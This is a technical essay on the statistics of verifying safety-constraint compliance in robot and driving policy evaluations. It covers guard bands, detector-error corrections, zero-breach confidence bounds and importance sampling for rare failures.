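Manufacturers and inspectors have long had to decide whether a part meets its specification when the gauge is imperfect. The standard guide to such decisions is JCGM 106, by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology. The International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML) reproduces the guide's text in *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012). The guide distinguishes the limit on the true value from the limit on the reading. The readings that count as compliant form the acceptance interval, and the gap between the two limits is the guard band.

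A wrong decision based on a reading is either a false acceptance, which passes something that breaks the limit, or a false rejection, which fails something that stays within it. The guide also calls a false acceptance a "false positive", because a positive result there means compliance. For a breach detector, a false positive is usually a false alarm, so "false acceptance" and "false rejection" are less ambiguous.

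Let $y$ be a reading of the margin and $u$ its standard uncertainty, here 5 cm. If the errors are normal and the evaluator knows nothing else about the margin, the probability that the constraint held is $\Phi(y/u)$. A reading of exactly zero gives 50 per cent. For at least 95 per cent, the reading must be at least

$$w=1.645\,u=1.645\times0.05\approx0.082\text{ m}.$$

This $w$ is the width of the one-sided guard band. The next table shows how often an episode's smallest reading would pass at several widths.

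| Guard band | Confidence at the edge of the band | Policy A passes | Policy B passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | over 99.99% | 93% |
| 8.2 cm | 95% | 99.96% | 48% |
| 10 cm | 97.7% | 99.93% | 36% |
| 11.6 cm | 99% | 99.9% | 25% |

The third row, with a band of $2u$, is the default in ISO 14253-1, a standard for inspecting manufactured parts. Even A's small failure rate matters if the evaluator requires every episode to pass. With a band of 8.2 cm and a new error in each episode, A would fail at least one of 1,000 episodes about a third of the time.

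A wider band lowers the risk to the people who share the room with the robot but raises the risk to the developer. OIML's guide calls the probability of a false acceptance the consumer's risk and that of a false rejection the producer's risk, after those who often suffer from each error. In one of its examples, a manufacturer of ball bearings must keep bad bearings sold as good to 0.1 per cent of production. Without inspection, the share would be 4.2 per cent. Tightening the acceptance limit from 2 to 1.7 micrometres meets the target, but the manufacturer then scraps good bearings amounting to about 7.5 per cent of production.

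This trade-off looks poor for B, because its true margin is almost always positive and so nearly all its failed episodes are false rejections. An evaluator who already knew the distribution of B's margins could work this out, since even after a reading of $-5$ cm, the probability of a real breach would be only about 0.04 per cent. But an evaluator whose instrument has a 5 cm error does not know that distribution, and would need a better instrument to learn it. With an error of 1 cm, the 95 per cent guard band shrinks to 1.6 cm and B passes in 99.8 per cent of episodes, so the evaluator can be strict and still rarely fail a policy that keeps the rule.

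Sometimes the guard band belongs on the other side of the limit. In the guide's example, the speed limit is 100 km/h and the radar has a relative uncertainty of 2 per cent, so police need a reading of about 107 km/h to be 99.9 per cent sure that the driver was speeding. Eurachem's *Use of uncertainty information in compliance assessment* (2021), a guide from a network of analytical laboratories, likewise recommends guard bands to make either correct acceptance or correct rejection more likely.

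Driving benchmarks sometimes allow a tolerance of this second kind. As *CCIL* (2023) describes, the official off-road measure in the nuPlan benchmark counts a scene only if a corner of the car is more than 0.3 m outside the drivable area, so it ignores a car that is 0.25 m over the edge. The tolerance may be reasonable if the map is imprecise, but it makes a low off-road rate weaker evidence that the car stayed on the road.

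An evaluator can also use both bands and leave the readings between them undecided. With 8.2 cm on each side of the limit, 48 per cent of B's episodes would count as compliant, about 0.1 per cent as breaches and 52 per cent as undecided. These figures better describe what an evaluator can establish about B using an instrument with a 5 cm error than a breach rate of 7 per cent does.

Guard bands of this kind do not cover a constant bias. If the wall's surveyed position is off by 5 cm, every reading is wrong by the same amount, and running more episodes will not reveal the error. The guide assumes the evaluator has already corrected all recognised errors of this sort.

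### Detectors that answer yes or no

Many breach detectors report no distance. A camera system might only flag whether the robot touched something, and it will sometimes miss a contact or flag a shadow. If $\theta$ is the true share of episodes with a breach, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, the expected share of flagged episodes is

$$q=d\,\theta+f\,(1-\theta) .$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives

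$$\theta=\frac{q-f}{d-f} .$$

Epidemiologists know this as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, from a 1978 paper on screening tests for disease. If the detector flags 0.6 per cent of episodes, raises false alarms in 0.5 per cent of clean ones and catches 90 per cent of breaches, the true breach rate is $0.1/89.5\approx0.11$ per cent, and about five in six alarms are false.

That figure treats 0.5 per cent as exact. In practice the evaluator estimates it by running the detector on episodes that a more accurate method has shown to be clean. With $n$ test episodes, $r$ clean calibration episodes and $m$ calibration episodes that contain a breach, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

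$$\frac{1}{(d-f)^2}\left[\frac{q(1-q)}{n}+\frac{f(1-f)(1-\theta)^2}{r}+\frac{d(1-d)\,\theta^2}{m}\right] .$$

The table keeps the three rates fixed and sets $m$ to 100.

| Test episodes | Clean calibration episodes | Corrected rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | false-alarm rate known exactly | 0.11% | 0.27 points |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.11% | 0.37 points |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 0.11% | 0.25 points |
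| 100,000 | 100,000 | 0.11% | 0.04 points |

Running a hundred times as many test episodes barely helps if the calibration stays the same, because the false-alarm rate is still estimated from five alarms in 1,000 clean episodes. That count is compatible with a rate anywhere from about 0.16 to 1.2 per cent. At the low end the true breach rate would be 0.49 per cent, and at the high end the formula gives a negative number. The last term of the variance is negligible here, so an evaluator who expects few breaches should label mostly clean episodes. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the same correction to language models that grade answers, and proposes a way to divide the calibration data to shorten the confidence interval.

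*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example of how weak calibration can make a corrected rate very uncertain. Of 225 pregnant women who took a rapid HIV test, 12 tested positive, or 5.3 per cent. Correcting for test errors reduced this to 2.4 per cent, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About four-fifths of the variance came from the false-alarm rate, which was estimated from only 32 uninfected people, one of whom tested positive.

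A rate cannot be negative, so analysts often replace a negative estimate with zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this when it corrects an automated judge that looks for similar pairs across reviews of scientific papers. Such a zero means only that false alarms alone could explain the record, not that there were no breaches. The interval therefore matters more than the estimate, and not every interval is suitable. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes that Rogan and Gladen's own interval performs poorly because it uses a normal approximation, while the other frequentist intervals in the comparison treat the detector's error rates as known. The study of AI reviewers instead uses a bootstrap, which resamples both the test data and the calibration data 10,000 times, corrects the estimate each time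 and takes the range of the middle 95 per cent.

The correction can also mislead when two policies, A and B, share one calibration. Suppose neither policy breaches the limit, but the camera system raises false alarms in 0.1 per cent of A's episodes and 1 per cent of B's, because B drives closer to the wall and the gap is harder to see. If the evaluator calibrates the detector on A and applies the result to both, the corrected breach rate is zero for A and 1 per cent for B.

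Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that when language models graded two other models' answers to biology questions, $d-f$ was about 0.3 higher for one model's answers than for the other's. Using the same calibration for both produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse. Fiedler also shows that the error from a mismatch grows as $1/(d-f)$, so it is larger when the detector is weak. The remedy is to calibrate separately for each policy, at least until the evaluator has checked that $d$ and $f$ are the same for all of them.

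The calibration breaches need the same care, because an engineer who stages them will tend to produce obvious ones. A detector that catches 90 per cent of hard collisions may catch only 45 per cent of light brushes. If the breaches in the test were all light brushes, the true rate in the example would be 0.22 per cent instead of 0.11 per cent.

### Breaches between readings

Even an exact instrument misses what happens between its readings. Suppose the margin can change by at most $L$ metres per second and the evaluator reads it every $\Delta t$ seconds. Between two readings $m_1$ and $m_2$, the margin cannot have fallen below

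$$\frac{m_1+m_2-L\,\Delta t}{2} ,$$

because it had to fall from the first value and climb back to the second in the time available. With $L=2$ m/s and $\Delta t=0.1$ s, two readings of 8 cm allow a dip to $-2$ cm, which is a breach. Readings of 8 and 20 cm allow a dip only to 4 cm. The largest possible drop below the lowest reading is $L\,\Delta t/2=0.1$ m, and it occurs when the two readings are equal.

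Adding this 10 cm to the 8.2 cm guard band gives an acceptance limit of 18.2 cm. A still passes in 99 per cent of episodes, but B passes in only 3 per cent. The 10 cm allowance is far too cautious for a robot beside a straight wall, because the robot cannot reverse direction instantly. If its acceleration towards or away from the wall is at most $a=2$ m/s², the margin can dip at most $a\,\Delta t^2/8=2.5$ mm below the lower of the two readings. The allowance is appropriate where the margin can change suddenly, for instance when people move near the robot.

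Driving simulations often use the same interval. The simulator in *CrashDiffuser* (2026), a method for generating dangerous traffic scenes, advances ten times a second, and *CCIL* evaluates its driving policy at the same rate. At a relative speed of 20 m/s, the gap between two cars can change by 2 m in one step. If the evaluator checks for contact only at each step, a collision in which the cars' corners touch for 0.03 seconds has about a 30 per cent chance of being recorded. Recording at a higher rate, or having the simulator compute the closest approach within each step, removes most of this error with little extra computation.

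### Missing and hidden data

Gaps in the record are rarely random. For instance, tall shelves may block a ceiling camera's view of the robot where the aisle is narrowest. Suppose that the robot goes behind the shelves in 100 of 1,000 episodes. The camera records 50 of these in full, including two breaches, but its view of the robot is blocked during the other 50. It records the remaining 900 episodes in full, and they contain no breaches.

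| Treatment of the 50 incomplete episodes | Breach rate |
|---|---|
| Leave them out | 0.21% |
| Let each complete episode behind the shelves count twice | 0.40% |
| Assume that none had a breach | 0.20% |
| Assume that all had a breach | 5.2% |

The second row uses inverse probability weighting to compensate for the missing half of the episodes behind the shelves. Each recorded episode counts in proportion to the number of similar episodes it represents. Edwards and colleagues used the method to account for the 19 of 244 survey participants who refused the HIV test, and their corrected estimate rose only from 2.4 to 2.5 per cent.

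Weighting assumes that the missing episodes resemble the recorded ones with the same known features. This assumption fails if breaches cause the gaps, for example when a collision knocks off the marker that the camera follows. The evaluator can then use only the last two rows, and a range from 0.2 to 5.2 per cent may be too wide to be useful.

The evaluator can use the formula for sampling gaps to classify some incomplete episodes. If the margin was 0.60 m before a half-second gap and 0.70 m after it, and changes by at most 2 m/s, it cannot have fallen below 0.15 m, so the evaluator can mark the episode as compliant. B is usually 8 cm from the limit when it disappears, so the evaluator could not tell whether it breached the limit during the same gap.

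Evaluators sometimes substitute another measure when the data they need is missing. The Lyft driving dataset does not provide the drivable area, so *CCIL* counts a scene as off-road if the car strays more than 2 m sideways from the human driver's path. A car could leave the road while staying within 2 m of that path, or be counted as off-road after a proper lane change. The substitute measures how closely the policy imitates the human driver, so its off-road rate is not comparable with nuPlan's.

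### When the simulator keeps the record

In a simulator the evaluator can read every position exactly, but the simulated constraint may differ from the real one. Contact forces are a good example. Many simulators treat a contact as a stiff spring. If an arm with an effective mass $m$ touches a surface at speed $v$ and the spring has stiffness $k$, all its kinetic energy goes into the spring at the moment of greatest compression, so the peak force is

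$$F=v\sqrt{mk} .$$

In an invented example, a 5 kg mass touches a surface at 0.2 m/s, and the force limit is 50 N. With a contact stiffness of 10,000 N/m, the simulator records a peak of 45 N and no breach. If the real surface is four times as stiff, the same touch produces a peak of 89 N. The policy's motion before contact is identical in both cases, so the result depends on the stiffness setting, which an engineer may have chosen to keep the simulation stable. The peak reaches the limit at 12,500 N/m, only a quarter above the simulator's value, so the evaluator should repeat the trials over a range of stiffnesses and check some contacts on the real machine.

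Margins measured before contact do not depend on the simulated stiffness, but they depend on the simulated shapes. If the real robot has a cable that sticks out 3 cm and the simulated robot does not, the measured margins can be up to 3 cm too large.

Recordings of human driving can help check whether a simulator measures breaches correctly. *Waymax* (2023) introduced a simulator, built on recorded traffic, that scores collisions as yes or no. When *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) used it to evaluate driving policies, the recorded human driving scored 0.61 per cent for collisions, 0.32 per cent for leaving the road, and 4.33 per cent for motion that the simulator classes as physically infeasible, although real cars had made those movements. People are unlikely to have crashed in one short scene out of 160. Some of these collisions may come from errors in the recorded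 positions, or from simulated cars that react differently from the original traffic. A difference of a few tenths of a percentage point between two policies' collision scores could therefore be due to measurement error.

Changes to the scoring software have a similar effect. In December 2023, *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (2023), a benchmark for simulated traffic, made its collision and off-road calculations more accurate, and most scores on those measures improved even though the simulated drivers had not changed. It kept both versions of the leaderboard online, so readers can avoid comparing new scores with old ones.

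A simulator learned from data can also leave out breaches because its training data contained hardly any. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) examines models that generate video of how a traffic scene will continue, trained almost entirely on footage of drives that ended safely. The researchers gave two such models, Vista and GEM, the opening frames of dashcam clips that ended in a crash, starting between 2 and 0.5 seconds before the impact. The models often generated a continuation with no crash. An evaluator who tested a policy inside such a model would record too few collisions, even with an accurate collision detector.

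The researchers' own model, trained on accident videos as well as routine driving, predicted collisions more faithfully. They tested it on 100 accident scenes and 150 clips without a collision, in effect measuring the simulator's detection and false-alarm rates. An evaluator of robots can test any simulator this way by restarting it from situations that preceded known breaches and from others that ended safely, then counting how often it reproduces each outcome.

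## What a test with few or no breaches can show

Suppose the instruments are now exact, and policies A and B have each completed 1,000 episodes without a breach. This makes a high breach probability implausible for either policy, because a policy that breaches often would probably have done so at least once. Either probability could still be above zero.

### The bound for a clean record

If a policy breaches with probability $p$ in each episode, and the episodes are independent, the probability of $n$ episodes without a breach is $(1-p)^n$. With $p$ at 1 per cent, 1,000 clean episodes in a row would happen about 4 times in 100,000. With $p$ at 0.1 per cent they would happen 37 per cent of the time, so a clean record is little evidence against that value. The 95 per cent upper confidence bound $U$ is the value at which the probability falls to 5 per cent:

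$$(1-U)^n=0.05,\qquad U=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n} .$$

The approximation is called the rule of three, and it works because $-\ln 0.05$ is almost exactly 3. For 1,000 clean episodes, the bound is 0.3 per cent for both policies, because it depends only on the number of episodes. This is about 10,000 times A's true breach probability and about 94 times B's.

An evaluator can rearrange the formula to find how many clean episodes a chosen limit requires. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, lists the first three rows of this table.

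| Breach probability to rule out | Clean episodes needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |
| One in a million | about 3 million |

A better analysis of the same yes-or-no results can't reduce these numbers. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), a paper on laser-based object detection for vehicles, points out that they are a minimum for any test that is valid for every distribution of outcomes and never treats fewer failures as weaker evidence.

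The 95 per cent describes the procedure. If a policy's breach probability is above 0.3 per cent, fewer than 5 per cent of 1,000-episode runs will have no breaches. The 95 per cent is not the probability that A's breach probability is below 0.3 per cent, which would also depend on what the evaluator believed before the trials.

A low upper bound on the breach probability per episode can still allow many breaches in use. At a probability of 0.3 per cent, the next 1,000 episodes would contain three breaches on average, with a 95 per cent chance of at least one. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) makes the same calculation for software agents that act without a person's approval. It adds that clean runs under human review bound the failure rate with review, while the operator needs to know the rate without it. Similarly, if an engineer follows a robot with an emergency stop during testing,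 the results bound its breach rate under that supervision.

### When some episodes contain a breach

A test that allows no breaches often fails good policies. To show that B breaches in at most 0.01 per cent of episodes, an evaluator needs 29,956 episodes without a breach. B's true breach probability is a third of that limit, but B would complete that many episodes without a breach only 39 per cent of the time.

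The Clopper–Pearson bound, which dates from 1934, extends the calculation to $k$ breaches in $n$ episodes. It is the breach probability at which $k$ or fewer breaches would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}U^j(1-U)^{n-j}=0.05 .$$

When $k=0$, this reduces to $(1-U)^n=0.05$. For larger $k$, software solves the equation for $U$, usually by computing the 95 per cent quantile of a beta distribution with parameters $k+1$ and $n-k$.

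| Breaches | Bound after 1,000 episodes | Episodes needed to show at most 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30% | 2,995 |
| 1 | 0.47% | about 4,740 |
| 2 | 0.63% | about 6,290 |
| 5 | 1.05% | about 10,510 |

To test against the limit of 0.01 per cent, an evaluator could run about 105,000 episodes and allow up to five breaches. A policy at the limit would still pass only 5 per cent of the time, but B would now pass about 88 per cent.

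Published bounds aren't always comparable, because papers use different confidence levels and different kinds of interval. *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Uddin, Khider and Bauer, 2026) reports a bound of 0.76 per cent for no failures in 300 trials, at 90 per cent confidence. At 95 per cent confidence, the bound would be 0.99 per cent. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses a two-sided interval, which splits the permitted error between the two ends. For 1,000 episodes without a breach, the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence is 0.37 per cent with a two-sided interval and 0.30 per cent with a one-sided one.

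The evaluator must also choose the number of episodes in advance. Suppose the limit is 0.1 per cent and the evaluator plans to pass a policy after 2,995 episodes with no breaches. A breach occurs, so the evaluator decides to continue to 4,742 episodes and allow one breach in total. Each rule alone has a 5 per cent risk of passing a policy whose true breach rate is at the limit, but together the risk is about 7.6 per cent. Adding more stopping points raises it further.

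Some methods let testers check the data repeatedly. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) uses an upper bound that holds at all times simultaneously, so testing can end as soon as the bound is low enough. The bound applies to the probability of a failure of a kind not yet seen in testing, which is useful when engineers already know how to handle the failures they have seen.

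### Intervals that shrink to nothing

The textbook interval for a proportion comes from the normal approximation. If $\hat p$ is the observed share of episodes with a breach, the interval is

$$\hat p\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}} ,$$

where $z$ depends on the confidence. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) uses nearly the same formula to plan large tests of AI systems. It works when there are many failures, but with none, $\hat p$ is zero and so is the interval's width. A policy that breaches in 0.1 per cent of episodes has a clean run of 1,000 episodes 37 per cent of the time, and each time this interval would put its breach probability at exactly zero. With one breach in 1,000 episodes, the one-sided 95 per cent limit from this formula is 0.26 per cent, which is lower than the exact bound for *no* breaches.

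The same problem arises when costs don't vary. Suppose a policy has a cost of exactly 15 in each of 100 episodes, the cost limit is 25, and the maximum possible cost per episode is 1,000. The sample variance is zero, so a normal interval for the mean cost contains only 15. But another policy might have a cost of 15 in 98 per cent of episodes and 1,000 in the rest. Its mean cost is 34.7, above the limit of 25, yet it would produce 100 costs of 15 in about 13 per cent of such tests.

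Zuo, Stradi and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints*, use a comparison of this kind to prove how much allowance a valid test needs. They scale costs to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose a test adds an allowance to the sample mean and passes the policy once the total is at most $\tau$, and its risk of ever passing a policy with a mean above $\tau$ is at most $\delta$. When all $n$ readings are identical and $n$ is large enough, the allowance must be at least

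$$\frac{(1-\tau)\ln(1/\delta)}{4n} .$$

It shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, but it is never zero.

An exact bound exists for this case. If all $n$ readings equal $m$, the upper end of the Gaffke interval, a confidence interval for the mean of bounded data, is

$$U=1-(1-m)\,\delta^{1/n} ,$$

as *Gaffke's confidence interval for the mean of bounded data* (2026) shows. With $m=0$ this is the zero-breach bound again. In the example, $m=0.015$ and $n=100$ give $U=0.044$, or a mean cost of 44 per episode. The evaluator would need 294 identical episodes to bring the bound below 25. *Exact, narrow and fast* (2026) notes that for yes-or-no data this interval is the same as Clopper–Pearson, and that a recent proof guarantees its coverage for bounded data in general.

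### Why steps are not independent trials

If the steps within an episode are not independent, counting each step as a trial can make the bound on breaches far too low. Ten clean episodes of 1,000 steps each would give an upper bound of $3/10{,}000$, or 0.03 per cent, on the share of steps in breach. But suppose a calibration fault affects one episode in ten and puts the robot inside the forbidden zone throughout. The true share is then 10 per cent, over 300 times that bound, yet ten episodes in a row would be clean 35 per cent of the time. Counting episodes instead gives a bound of $1-0.05^{1/10}$, or 26 per cent, which allows for the fault.

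Even weak dependence removes most of the information. If any two steps in the same episode have a correlation of $\rho$, the average over $T$ steps is only as precise as an average over

$$\frac{T}{1+(T-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With $T=1{,}000$ and $\rho=0.1$, this is about ten.

The evaluator therefore has to decide what counts as one independent trial. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* calls it a unit, which may be a single frame or a whole recorded sequence. Showing a failure rate of at most 1 per cent takes 299 units without a failure, which could be 30 seconds of driving at ten frames a second or 299 separate drives. Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems*, record a single yes or no for each episode, according to whether it satisfied a rule that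 covers the whole episode. They calculate their intervals from new episodes run after training, when the policies no longer change.

Episodes can depend on each other too. If an engineer calibrates the range sensor every morning and runs 100 episodes a day for ten days, a calibration error affects all 100 episodes of that day, so the evaluator has only ten independent trials of that fault. Even 1,000 independent clean episodes of one trained policy are evidence about only that policy. A claim that the training method produces safe policies needs many training runs. Three clean runs are still consistent, at 95 per cent confidence, with a failure rate as high as 63 per cent.

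Multiplying probabilities can also give the wrong answer when the events share a hidden cause. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies tests of whether an AI agent could complete a dangerous task with several stages, in which testers start the agent at each stage separately. If a hidden condition holds with probability $r$, and every attempt succeeds when it holds and fails when it doesn't, each stage on its own has a success rate of $r$. Multiplying the rates for two stages gives $r^2$, but the agent completes both with probability $r$. When $r$ is 1 per cent, the product is too low by a factor of 100.

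The meaning of a clean record also depends on what happens after a failed attempt. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues consider a task with four stages and ten failed attempts at each. They want to show, at 97.5 per cent confidence, that the agent has at most a 1 per cent chance of completing the task. The record supports this claim for up to 169 further attempts by their analytic bound if every failure sends the agent back to the start, but for only ten attempts if the agent keeps its progress.

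### What the smallest margin adds

Margins let the evaluator say more about A and B from the same 1,000 episodes. Let $m_{\min}$ be the smallest margin in $N$ independent episodes. With confidence $1-(1-e)^N$, at least a fraction $1-e$ of future episodes will have a margin of $m_{\min}$ or more. Krasowski and colleagues use this result to check robot controllers, with robustness as the margin.

The proof resembles the one for clean records. Let $q$ be the margin that separates the worst fraction $e$ of episodes from the rest. The chance that none of the $N$ test episodes falls in that worst fraction is $(1-e)^N$. Otherwise, at least one has a margin of $q$ or less, so $m_{\min}$ is at most $q$, and at least a fraction $1-e$ of all episodes have margins of at least $m_{\min}$.

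With $N=1{,}000$ and 95 per cent confidence, $e$ is again 0.3 per cent. The smallest margin in 1,000 episodes is typically about 14 cm for A and 1.5 cm for B. The evaluator can then claim that at least 99.7 per cent of episodes stay at least 14 cm from the limit for A, but only at least 1.5 cm for B.

Margins of other ranks give bounds for smaller shares of episodes. For example, at 95 per cent confidence, at least 99 per cent of episodes have a margin no smaller than the fifth smallest in a run of 1,000. The fifth-smallest margin is typically about 19 cm for A and 2.8 cm for B, and it depends less on a single unusual episode than the smallest margin does.

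A's 14 cm margin does not lower the bound on its breach probability, which stays at 0.3 per cent. The calculation does not limit what happens in the remaining 0.3 per cent of episodes, where the robot might come within 13 cm of the limit or drive through it. Inferring a smaller breach probability requires an assumption about the shape of the tail, as in the extrapolation from near-breaches.

The result also assumes that the sampled conditions match those in the claim and that the policy's behaviour doesn't change. Krasowski and colleagues first test a safe controller with random disturbances added to its commands, then train a policy to choose the disturbances. The allowed disturbances are the same, but the trained policy may choose one extreme disturbance every time, so they repeat the test after training.

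### How much slack a test needs

No finite test can reliably fail every policy above the limit and also reliably pass a policy exactly at it. A policy just above the limit produces almost the same records as one exactly at it, and the difference shrinks to nothing as the two get closer. So if a test has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing any policy above the limit, it also has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing one exactly at the limit, however many episodes the evaluator runs. This matters for constrained training because the best policy under a binding constraint has an expected cost exactly equal to the limit.

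Keeping the cost slightly below the limit barely improves a policy's chance of passing. Suppose a policy has a cost of exactly 24 in every episode, where the limit is 25 and the maximum possible cost is 1,000. Zuo, Stradi and colleagues' result implies that any valid test with a 5 per cent risk of a false pass has at most a 6.1 per cent chance of passing this policy within 100 episodes, even though its cost never varies.

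Hoeffding's inequality gives a number of episodes that is sufficient for any outcomes between 0 and 1. With confidence $1-\delta$, the true mean is at most

$$\bar X+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}} ,$$

where $\bar X$ is the sample mean. For the square root to be no larger than the slack $s$, the evaluator needs $n\ge\ln(1/\delta)/(2s^2)$. At 95 per cent confidence and a slack of 0.01, this is about 15,000 episodes. The policy then passes if its sample mean is no higher than its true mean, which may happen only about half the time. Four times as many episodes are enough for it to pass at least 95 per cent of the time.

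| Slack, on a scale from 0 to 1 | Slack in cost, if the maximum is 1,000 | Episodes for an allowance equal to the slack | Episodes to pass at least 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 150 | 600 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 15,000 | 60,000 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 1.5 million | 6 million |
| 0 | 0 | no number is enough | no number is enough |

Halving the slack quadruples the number of test episodes needed. In the earlier example with a safe and a fast policy, each unit of slack lowered the reward by 0.2. If an episode's total cost could be as high as 1,000, a designer who cut the slack from 10 to 5 would gain 1 unit of reward but need 60,000 episodes instead of 15,000.

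Hoeffding's inequality is conservative because it has to hold for the most variable outcomes possible. For a policy that never breaches, showing a breach probability of at most 0.1 per cent takes 1.5 million episodes with Hoeffding's inequality and 2,995 with the zero-breach bound. Showing that the policy with a constant cost of 15 meets its limit of 25 takes 15,000 episodes with Hoeffding's inequality and 294 with the exact bound.

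Benchmark evaluations are far smaller than this. Tomilin and colleagues use 128 episodes. With that number and a maximum cost of 1,000, Hoeffding's allowance is 108 per episode, so even a sample mean of zero could not show compliance with a limit of 25. The exact bound would just show compliance if all 128 episodes had no cost, since it would put the mean cost at 23 or less, so a sample mean slightly below 25 is very weak evidence of compliance.

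### Making rare breaches more common

Estimating a small breach probability $p$, rather than bounding it, also takes many episodes. For a relative error of 10 per cent, plain sampling needs roughly $100/p$ episodes, or about 3 million for policy B. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (Corso, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the figure as $10^{11}$ for a failure probability of one in a billion.

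Importance sampling reduces this number by making dangerous conditions more common in the test and correcting for it afterwards. If conditions $x$ have probability $p(x)$ in use and $q(x)$ in the test, each breach counts with weight $w(x)=p(x)/q(x)$, and the estimate is

$$\hat P=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i)\,b_i ,$$

where $b_i$ is 1 if episode $i$ contains a breach and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a person steps into the robot's path in 1 per cent of episodes, the robot breaches its limit in 2 per cent of those, and it never breaches otherwise. The true breach probability is 0.02 per cent, so 1,000 ordinary episodes would probably contain no breach. If the evaluator instead makes a simulated person step out in half of 1,000 episodes, about ten will contain a breach. Each breach has a weight of $0.01/0.5=0.02$, so the estimate is $10\times0.02/1{,}000$, or 0.02 per cent. Its standard error is about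 0.006 percentage points. Ordinary testing would need about 50,000 episodes to achieve the same standard error.

The correction needs the true frequency of the dangerous condition. If people actually step out in 3 per cent of episodes, the estimate is only a third of the correct value, and further simulation won't reveal the error.

### Finding the dangerous conditions

In this example the evaluator knew which condition was dangerous. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) showed how to learn this when the final policy fails too rarely to provide enough data. They trained a neural network to predict the probability of failure, $f(x)$, from the starting conditions $x$, using data from earlier versions of the policy, saved during training, which failed more often.

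They used the predictor in two ways. To find a single failure, they drew many starting conditions at random, ran the policy from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the policy failed. To estimate the failure probability, they sampled starting conditions in proportion to $p(x)\sqrt{f(x)}$, where $p(x)$ is how common a starting condition is and $f(x)$ is its predicted risk, then reweighted the results to correct for the uneven sampling. The square root minimizes the estimate's variance if the predictor is exact and the outcome still depends partly on chance. Of two equally common starting conditions, one with four times the predicted risk is tested twice as often.

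Uesato and colleagues tested this on a simulated car, which failed if it hit a wall, and a simulated humanoid, which failed if it fell. The search figures below are medians over five trained policies. The estimation figures are the number of episodes needed for the estimate to be within a factor of three of the true failure probability 95 per cent of the time.

| | Random testing | With the predictor |
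|---|---|---|
| Car: episodes to find a failure | 1,000 | 5 |
| Humanoid: episodes to find a failure | 110,000 | 33 |
| Car: episodes to estimate the probability | 11,000 | 750 |
| Humanoid: episodes to estimate the probability | 510,000 | 15,000 |

The search cut the number of episodes needed by a median factor of 198 for the car and 3,100 for the humanoid. These figures exclude the episodes used to train the predictor, which were already available from training the policies. Random testing would need over 300,000 episodes to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the median humanoid fall even once, which is more episodes than its entire training used.

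They also compared 50 versions of the humanoid policy. After 500,000 episodes of random testing in total, 36 versions had never failed, so the evaluator could not rank those 36, just as clean counts cannot rank A and B. With the predictor, the evaluator could choose a version over three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing.

Corso and colleagues extended the idea from starting conditions to disturbances throughout an episode. They trained a second policy to choose disturbances that make a pendulum controller fail, then reweighted the results. An episode's weight is now a product over all its steps. If the disturbance at each of 100 steps is 1.1 times as likely in use as in the test, the episode's weight is about 13,800, and a single such episode can dominate the estimate.

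The same difficulty arises when a language model writes a long answer one token (piece of text) at a time. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) change a copy of the model so that it produces a rare output more often, while limiting how far each step departs from the original. They studied more than 300 events in two small models, with probabilities down to one in a billion. For events rarer than one in ten million in their most easily checked setting, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even counting the training of the copy. The estimates were still rough. With 128 samples per estimate on the smaller model, the 95th percentile of the error averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 16.

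### Missed causes and low estimates

A search can make one kind of breach common and miss another. Suppose the robot from the reweighting example also has the frozen-sensor fault described earlier, which causes a breach in one episode in 2,000. The true breach probability is then about 0.07 per cent, but the evaluator still makes only the person appear more often. In most runs of 1,000 episodes the sensor never freezes, and the estimate is around 0.02 per cent, less than a third of the true value. It still looks precise, because its standard error is only 0.006 percentage points.

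Importance sampling is still correct on average here, because in the remaining runs a frozen sensor usually adds a breach with a weight of about 2, which makes the estimate far too high. But the evaluator normally sees only one run, and most runs give an estimate that is too low. The method is unbiased only if every condition that can cause a breach has some chance of appearing in the test. If the simulator cannot freeze the sensor, the estimate is too low on average as well.

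Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates will often be too low if the predictor underrates the risk of some starting conditions. They argue that a predictor trained on weaker policies tends to overrate the risk instead, and that random testing would usually find no failures in a practical number of trials. But they also assume that the final policy's failures are related to those of its earlier versions, and a policy that has learned to avoid its old mistakes may make new ones. When they reran the situations in which the humanoid had fallen during training, one of the five policies did not fall in any of them, although it still fell in others.

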